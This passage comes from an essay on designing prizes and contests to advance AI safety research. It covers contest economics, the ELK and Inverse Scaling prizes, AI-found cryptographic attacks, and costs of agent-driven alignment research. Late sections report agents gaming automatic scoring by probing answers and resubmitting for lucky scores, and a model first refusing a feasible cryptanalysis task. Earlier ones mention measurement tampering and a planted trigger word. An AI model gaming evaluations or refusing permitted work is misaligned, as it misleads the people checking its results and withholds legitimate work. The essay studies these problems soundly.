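Differences in research funding do not seem to explain the result. In a subset of 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, Jin and colleagues found that this funding stayed flat after the prize. Prize money was associated with only 1.9% more growth in citations, compared with 5.3% for prizes confined to one discipline. Prizes that honoured recent work had the strongest association with growth. A sponsor of an AI safety award might therefore do better to honour a recent paper than a distinguished career. However, the prizes studied were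 all recognition prizes, and an inducement prize could work differently.

### What entrants wanted from the Progressive Automotive X Prize

Economic models of contests usually assume that entrants want the prize money, or a patent they can profit from. In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues tested this by following a $10 million contest for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They watched events, interviewed teams and organisers, and surveyed the entrants.

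The contest began with 111 teams and 136 vehicles. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that three teams each spent more than they could have won. When the researchers asked about motives, "winning the prize" came fifth, behind aims such as publicity, a better reputation and addressing environmental concerns.

People may play down their interest in money when a researcher asks. But the make-up of the teams also suggests that the contest attracted attention. Campbell's thesis on the same contest, *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, found that 35% of the teams had not existed before it. Of the teams that already existed, 17% had worked on something other than vehicles.

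Campbell also found that teams more interested in the money and the competition tended to do better, while those more interested in recognition tended to do worse. These are correlations within a single contest, but they suggest that prize money may help attract the teams most likely to win, even if publicity attracts most of the entrants.

A contest can also change priorities inside an established company. Elastec, an American maker of oil-spill equipment, had several undeveloped ideas for a better machine. When a $1.4 million prize for cleaning up oil appeared, the company put ten engineers on those ideas for 60 days. It won in 2011 with a machine that recovered oil four times as fast as the industry standard. Ten average Anthropic employees would cost about $2.1 million for the same 60 days.

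### When a small purse puts people off

If the size of a prize signals how much a problem matters, a small prize might suggest that the problem is unimportant. Money can also change how people think about a task they would have done for its own sake. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998).

Researchers gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an aptitude test and paid each of them 60 shekels for coming. Forty of the students got nothing more and answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Forty others earned an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer and averaged 23.1. Students who earned one or three shekels per correct answer averaged more than 34.

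A second experiment, with teenagers collecting for charity in pairs, had a similar result. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs who kept 1% collected 154, and pairs who kept 10% collected 219. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that people who receive any payment start to judge a task by what it pays.

Sponsors may not expect a small payment to lower performance. In another part of the study, 53 students each earned a shekel for every question that an assigned test-taker got right. They could choose whether that person would receive a tenth of it, and 46 chose to pay, although the averages above suggest that test-takers do worse with that payment than with none.

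The evidence for the drop in performance is not very strong, however. In both experiments the drop was significant only at the 10% level, and much of it came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the students paid a tenth of a shekel got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the unpaid students. Without these low scorers, the paid students averaged 30.7 and the unpaid students 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News also found that scores varied far more within groups than between them.

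A contest also differs from a test in that its entrants choose to take part and the winner gets public credit as well as cash. Small prizes have not kept people away from contests that were easy to enter. In September 2010, the $10 million car contest had fewer than 130 registered teams, while more than 500 entered a $10,000 contest in The Economist for ideas on capturing carbon dioxide. Building a car takes far more work than writing a proposal, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of prize size alone, but the $10,000 prize evidently did not make climate change look unimportant.

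The risk is probably greatest when a sponsor asks for months of skilled work and offers a few hundred dollars. Such a sponsor would do better to give the winner a medal or a conference talk instead of cash. The agricultural society's medals show that this can work when people respect the sponsor.

### The Clay list

The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems have kept their standing since 2000, even though inflation has cut the value of each $1 million prize by nearly half. AI labs turned to this list in 2026 to try to prove what their models could do. The institute says it intended the problems as "foci" for work by successive generations.

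Part of the institute's agenda predated its prizes, and mathematicians already knew the Riemann hypothesis was important before there was $1 million for solving it. David Hilbert included it in a list of 23 problems in 1900, with no money attached, and mathematicians worked through that list for much of the century. In 1998 Stephen Smale published 18 problems for the next century, also without prizes, including four that Clay chose two years later.

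The money may have mattered more to people outside mathematics. A million-dollar prize for solving a math problem is an easy story for a newspaper, and the public knows Clay's list far better than Smale's. To test whether mathematicians also responded to the money, one could compare how many papers they wrote after 2000 on Clay's problems and on those that appeared only in Smale's list. No such study seems to exist.

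Clay could also choose problems that would stay the same, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. AI safety has few such problems because the systems it studies change every few months. Delaney thinks interpretability could change enough within a year to make a prize for a particular approach seem much less relevant. A lasting list of prize problems would have to name goals, such as getting an AI to report what it knows, and leave the methods open.

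One influential list of AI safety research problems offered no prizes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published in 2016, described five practical problems, such as stopping a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish faster. Other researchers have cited it thousands of times. A sponsor therefore has to ask what prize money would add to a well-written list.

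### What followed the ELK and Inverse Scaling contests

Researchers took up the ELK problem after the 2022 contest. That December, Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to tell from a language model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. In 2023 Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, released four test datasets for catching an AI that tampers with the measurements people use to check it, like the thief and the camera in the ELK example. Later that year researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group, trained models to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then tried to recover the right answers from the models' internal activity.

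It is hard to credit the contest with this work, which might have appeared without the $274,000 in prizes. The Alignment Research Center published its long report on ELK in December 2021, a few weeks before it offered any money, and the later papers address the problem as the report posed it. The contest probably brought the report more readers, and through it the center found people who were good at the problem, including Jacob Hilton, who later worked there.

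The Inverse Scaling Prize's influence is easier to trace because its organisers published the 11 winning tasks as a set of tests that others could use. In one task, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, even though luck decided how it turned out. Larger models had been more likely than small ones to judge the bet by its result. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used this task to show that GPT-4 had overcome the problem.

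The contest put a question on the labs' agenda. Researchers at Google, led by Jason Wei, ran all 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing as those in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in the largest ones. It kept falling on only four.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere extended the idea from larger models to longer reasoning, and found tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. One of them, Ethan Perez, had helped to organise the original contest and might well have pursued the subject without it, so this paper is weaker evidence of the contest's influence than the work at OpenAI and Google. Those two uses are impressive for prizes of $5,000 each, though the organisers could have written some of the tasks themselves.

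The ARC Prize had a similar influence on AI capabilities, and not only at the labs. It received 90 papers in 2025, up from 47 in 2024, although the number of teams hardly changed. It also offered prizes for papers, so it is hard to separate the appeal of the puzzles from that of the money.

To know what a prize caused, evaluators must estimate what would have happened without it. *Innovation inducement prizes* identifies this as the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes, and it remains unsolved. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs prizes, describes the evidence on what prizes cause as "still emerging", partly because sponsors tailor each prize closely to its problem.

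A sponsor could improve on this by copying the agricultural society's rotation. It could publish descriptions of 20 safety problems of similar importance and draw lots to decide which ten would carry a $50,000 prize. Two years later it could count the papers and new authors on each problem. Drawing lots would keep the sponsor from favoring problems that were already growing. With only 20 problems, though, the test could miss an effect as large as the 37% rise in newcomers that Jin and colleagues found, because some problems would attract far more people than others for reasons unrelated to the prizes.

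### When the target is wrong

If prizes steer researchers, they can steer them badly. Delaney warns that a prize may pull people away from more important work, and that entrants will exploit any gap between the stated criteria and what the sponsor wants.

Netflix found such a gap. It wanted happier customers, but it paid $1 million for better predictions of the ratings they gave to films. It never used the full winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

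AI models can also score higher on a test because they trained on similar questions. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the ARC Prize organisers noticed that it used the correct numbers for the colours in ARC puzzles, although nobody had told it that it was solving one. They concluded that its training data had probably included many such puzzles, which may have raised its score. This would be more dangerous with a safety test, because a lab might release a model based on the result.

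Sometimes a prize's goal is out of reach. In 1852 the agricultural society offered £1,000, far more than its usual prizes, for a manure as good as imported Peruvian guano. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that nobody won.

The harm from a badly chosen prize target depends on what entrants would otherwise have done. AI safety loses almost nothing if a software engineer spends a free month on a poorly chosen safety puzzle, and it may gain a recruit. If an experienced safety researcher does the same, the field loses a month of better work. Experienced researchers are also harder to divert. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that even grants only weakly persuade scientists to change direction, which limits both the harm from bad prizes and the benefit from good ones.

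Sponsors can limit the harm further by running short contests and replacing the task when it stops being useful. The agricultural society gave up its rotation after progress on some machines levelled off. The ARC Prize has introduced harder puzzles as models mastered the old ones. Before an AI safety contest opens, experts could try to cheat the scoring, and the sponsor could change the rules if they succeed.

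### Designing a prize for attention

A sponsor that mainly wants attention should expect to spend more on running the contest than on prizes. The agricultural society's trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year in 1878, while its cash awards averaged about £150 per show over the century. Its engineers invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough, and its journal published the judges' detailed reports, which were useful to people who had not entered.

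Strict judging makes a prize a stronger signal of quality. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that would bind sheaves of corn, but withheld it because none of the entries worked well enough. Cyrus McCormick, an American manufacturer who had entered that year, won the medal a year later with an improved machine. Promising to pay the best entry whatever its quality reassures people that the money will be paid, but employers will learn less from the result. For AI safety, the ideal judges would be researchers whose opinion entrants' future employers already trust.

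Sponsors should usually offer more prizes instead of bigger ones. If the society's results held for AI safety, a sponsor with $1 million would get at least 50% more entrants by offering 20 prizes of $50,000 than by offering five of $200,000. The estimate comes from Victorian farm machinery, so applying it to AI safety is a large extrapolation, and it covers the number of entrants, not their quality. A sponsor that needs a few expensive teams should still offer fewer, larger prizes.

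Organizers have to work on publicity throughout the contest. "You can't just put up the money, walk away," Fiona Murray told MIT News. The car contest held a series of public races to make its winners famous. A safety contest could publish a live leaderboard and invite the finalists to present their work to the labs. Delaney recommends well-known endorsers and interesting problems, and attributes some of the appeal of Jane Street's puzzle to how interesting it is.

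The task should be clear enough that a newcomer can start within a day, and the sponsor should publish the data and scoring programs so that people can keep using them after the contest. Even careful organisers get the rules wrong at first. The car contest's organisers had to split it into two divisions and add two races after teams had already committed. A small trial round would catch some of these problems before they affected anyone's plans.

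Prestige is the hardest thing for a prize sponsor to buy. The agricultural society had a royal charter and shows that typically attracted about 100,000 visitors, whereas the organisers of the first AI Alignment Prize blamed a lack of prestige when entries dwindled. A new sponsor can gain some prestige by working with a university or a major conference. It should also let entrants keep anything else they can earn from their work. The Royal Society of Arts, an older and equally distinguished body, at first refused prizes to patented inventions. According to *Prestige and Profit*, a study of its awards from 1750 to 1850, inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes.

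## Does cheap AI research labour make small purses worth more?

AI agents, which are models that plan their own steps, run programs and check the results, have made some research much cheaper, so a fixed purse might pay for more work each year. If agents do most of an entrant's work, the main cost is no longer the pay that people forgo but the bill for using the model, which is falling fast. This argument is strongest for safety problems whose solutions a computer can check. For many of those, though, a sponsor could now run the agents itself instead of holding a contest.

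### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is genuine. A team that included researchers from Leiden and Amsterdam designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and a model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours. Using the model cost about $100,000.

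The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK's security depends. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. One agent rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second made it work. The researcher mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

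For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long for the same protection, which removes much of the reason to choose HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

At Anthropic's average cost per employee, a week of the researcher's time adds about $25,000. That brings the total to about $125,000, four-fifths of it for model usage. This is the cost of one successful project, and Anthropic has not said how many similar projects found nothing. If one in five succeeds, each success costs about $625,000.

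### The falling price of AI work

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

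If the 13-fold rate applied to the HAWK attack, work of the same difficulty would cost about $7,700 in July 2027, or $21,000 at the 4.7-fold rate.

Both figures may be too low, because the first system to reach a score often does so wastefully. The cost of solving an original ARC puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 to $12, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to newer systems making fewer attempts in parallel. Benchmarks also leave out much of the cost of research. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended work also needs retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected these costs to fall more slowly.

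People also respond to cheaper AI by using more of it. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that OpenAI's researchers now use about $600 of AI a day, and some use more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, the first figure comes to $150,000 a year and the second to $1.75 million, which is more than an average Anthropic employee costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this usage, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Contest entrants would probably also spend their savings on running more agents than their rivals.

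### Agents doing alignment research

Two experiments by Anthropic and its research fellows in 2026 tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. In the first, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model usage. The two researchers' time would have cost about $49,000 at Anthropic's average rate.

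The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another leading method on a commercial Claude model with Anthropic's training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The second experiment covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave a team of five AI agents up to 48 hours to work on each failure. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and kept improving the ones that scored well. For comparison, 28 safety researchers were paid $150 an hour and each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the researchers worked on.

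An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. If chips rent for $3 an hour, training about 150 models for half an hour each would add about $225. The search therefore cost about $1,200, the same as eight hours of a human researcher's time.

The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of 150 noisy results also overstates the winner's performance. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

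These methods carried over to other models better than the method from the first experiment did, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, an agent spent 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Agents still need people for less structured work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks its staff do. The six included the two most capable models on Epoch's own index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

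### The break-even purse with agents

Suppose two students who could each earn $60,000 a year spend two months on an entry and $100,000 on agent usage. Together they forgo $20,000 in pay, so entering costs them $120,000. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, they need a purse of $1.2 million to break even on average. The table compares them with other teams that have the same chance of winning and want only the cash.

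| Team | Pay forgone | Computing | Break-even purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, two months, with agents | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1.2M |
| The same, with agents 13 times cheaper | $20,000 | $7,700 | $277,000 |
| Two students, six months, few agents | $60,000 | $10,000 | $700,000 |
| Two average Anthropic employees, two months, with agents | $427,000 | $100,000 | $5.3M |
| Five non-profit researchers on $200,000, one year | $1M | none | $10M |
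| Five average Anthropic employees, one year | $6.4M | none | $64M |

If two students with agents can match five salaried researchers, the purse can be about an eighth of what the non-profit team would need, and less than a fiftieth of what the Anthropic team would need. But students with agents need a larger purse than the students who worked for six months with $10,000 of computing. At today's prices, agents would have to raise those students' chance of winning from 10% to 17% to be worth the extra cost. The purse for two months of the students' time must be at least $200,000, however cheap agents become.

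Paying for agents is also harder for the students than forgoing pay, because they need the cash in advance. Under the model of caution used earlier, students with $1 million each in wealth and future earnings would enter only for a purse of at least $1.6 million. Students who can draw on only $100,000 each would need a purse of more than $700 million, so in practice they would not enter. If the sponsor or a lab gave them free model usage, a purse of $336,000 would be enough. The labs that supplied DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave finalists this kind of help on a smaller scale.

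### More rivals, and labs with better models

Cheap entry attracts more teams, which cancels some of the saving. If 83 equally good teams each spend $120,000, the break-even purse is $10 million, the same as for ten teams of five non-profit researchers. The sponsor gets far more agent-hours for that money, but many of the agents may try the same thing if the teams all use the same few models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for the flattery problem used one published technique.

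Variety of ideas may matter less for problems that can be solved by persistence. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their progress. In the earlier experiment, however, nine agents did better when the researchers gave each a different direction to explore. A sponsor can do this with its own agents, but contest entrants choose their own directions.

Labs also have models that their rivals cannot use. Anthropic had not released Mythos when it published the HAWK attack, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), so most outsiders could not have bought the same work for $100,000. At OpenAI, usage per researcher rose from about $150 a day to $600 between July and late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained early access to GPT-6 Astra.

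Labs' cheaper computing is a smaller advantage. If a lab's cost is a fifth of the retail price, as may have been true for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, usage priced at $100,000 costs it $20,000. Two average Anthropic employees would still forgo $427,000 in pay over two months, so the students' entry would be much cheaper. But if a lab's better model halves the students' chance of winning, the purse they need to break even doubles to $2.4 million.

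Closed models may not keep their lead for long. Epoch AI finds that the best open model trails them by six to seven months in cybersecurity. A sponsor that can wait that long could give outsiders a fairer chance by requiring entrants to use open models, as the ARC Prize does.

### The cost of checking

Anthropic's second cryptographic result shows that checking can cost more than discovery. The cipher AES protects much of the world's internet traffic. Its standard 128-bit form scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong it is. Mythos at first refused to look for a better attack on the grounds that one was impossible. After some encouragement, it took about a week and roughly $100,000 to find an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

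Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. At Anthropic's average, their time cost about $200,000, twice as much as finding the attack. They were not cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

AI could greatly increase the number of written entries that judges have to read. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI. The ELK contest received 197 proposals. If agents had helped entrants send ten times as many, and judges paid $150 an hour had spent two hours on each, judging would have cost $591,000, more than twice what the contest paid out.

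Automatic scoring avoids that cost, but agents exploit weaknesses in it. Wen and colleagues gave their agents unlimited submissions. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which was right, and others retrained a model repeatedly and kept the version that happened to score highest. The researchers had predicted none of this, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten. Chen and colleagues, who hid one test from their agents and had another model inspect the agents' code, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions in the hope of a lucky score. A contest could score each final entry once, on a test that entrants have never seen.

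Many safety questions have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may disagree. One fuzzy task is judging whether good behaviour in tests means that a more capable model will behave well in use, and people may be systematically wrong about it. Training agents to produce research that people approve of removes only the errors reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose the remaining errors, but in alignment a lab might discover one only after releasing a dangerous model.

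Delaney suggests sponsors could save expert time by waiting for more advanced AI to judge entries. That could work for tasks with clear success criteria. When the criteria are unclear, a judge built from the same model as the entrant may share its mistakes, so a sponsor would at least want AI judges from several developers and some human checks.

### Waiting, or buying the work directly

A sponsor that expects prices to keep falling might wait. In the students' case, waiting a year would cut the break-even purse from $1.2 million to $277,000. That makes sense if having the answer a year sooner is worth less than the $923,000 saved. Somebody may also solve the problem in the meantime for other reasons. But a safety method for today's models may be of little use by then, and a delay could do harm if labs are about to release models with the flaw the method is meant to fix.

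Buying the work is often better than offering a prize. Anthropic has published the software behind the second experiment, so a sponsor with a suitable test could run the agents itself. It could also hire teams one at a time until one succeeds. Suppose each of ten teams has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem. The sponsor would pay for about two attempts on average, or $240,000, while a contest among all ten would need a $1.2 million purse. Hiring teams in turn used to take years, but agents can finish an attempt in days.

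A prize can also attract entrants who have something the sponsor cannot buy, such as an unusual idea or access to an unreleased model.

### Tasks that a small purse could pay for

A small purse can now cover the cost of finding training fixes for known failures in small models. A search like those in the second experiment costs about $1,200, and a week of a student's time adds about the same. An entrant with a one-in-ten chance of winning would break even on average with a purse of about $24,000, less than half of what Jane Street offered for its backdoor puzzle. But a sponsor that already has a good test should usually run the search itself, then pay to try the result on larger models.

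A modest purse could also pay for finding flaws that entrants can demonstrate by running an attack. For example, people would need to try to break the chip-verification devices that Delaney proposes. A $250,000 purse would cover an attack as expensive as the one on HAWK if the entrant had an even chance of winning. Some flaws cost far less to find, as Jane Street's puzzle showed.

The cost of new tests is harder to estimate. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and trying ideas to designing tests that agents can work on without gaming them. Agents can help write the questions, but people must still decide whether the test measures the right thing. A $50,000 prize like SafeBench's could pay a student for a few months of that work, but only if the student were nearly certain to win.

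AI agents could produce proposals for a problem like ELK at almost no cost. But $50,000 would pay two experts, at $150 an hour each, for only about a month to check whether the best proposal was right.
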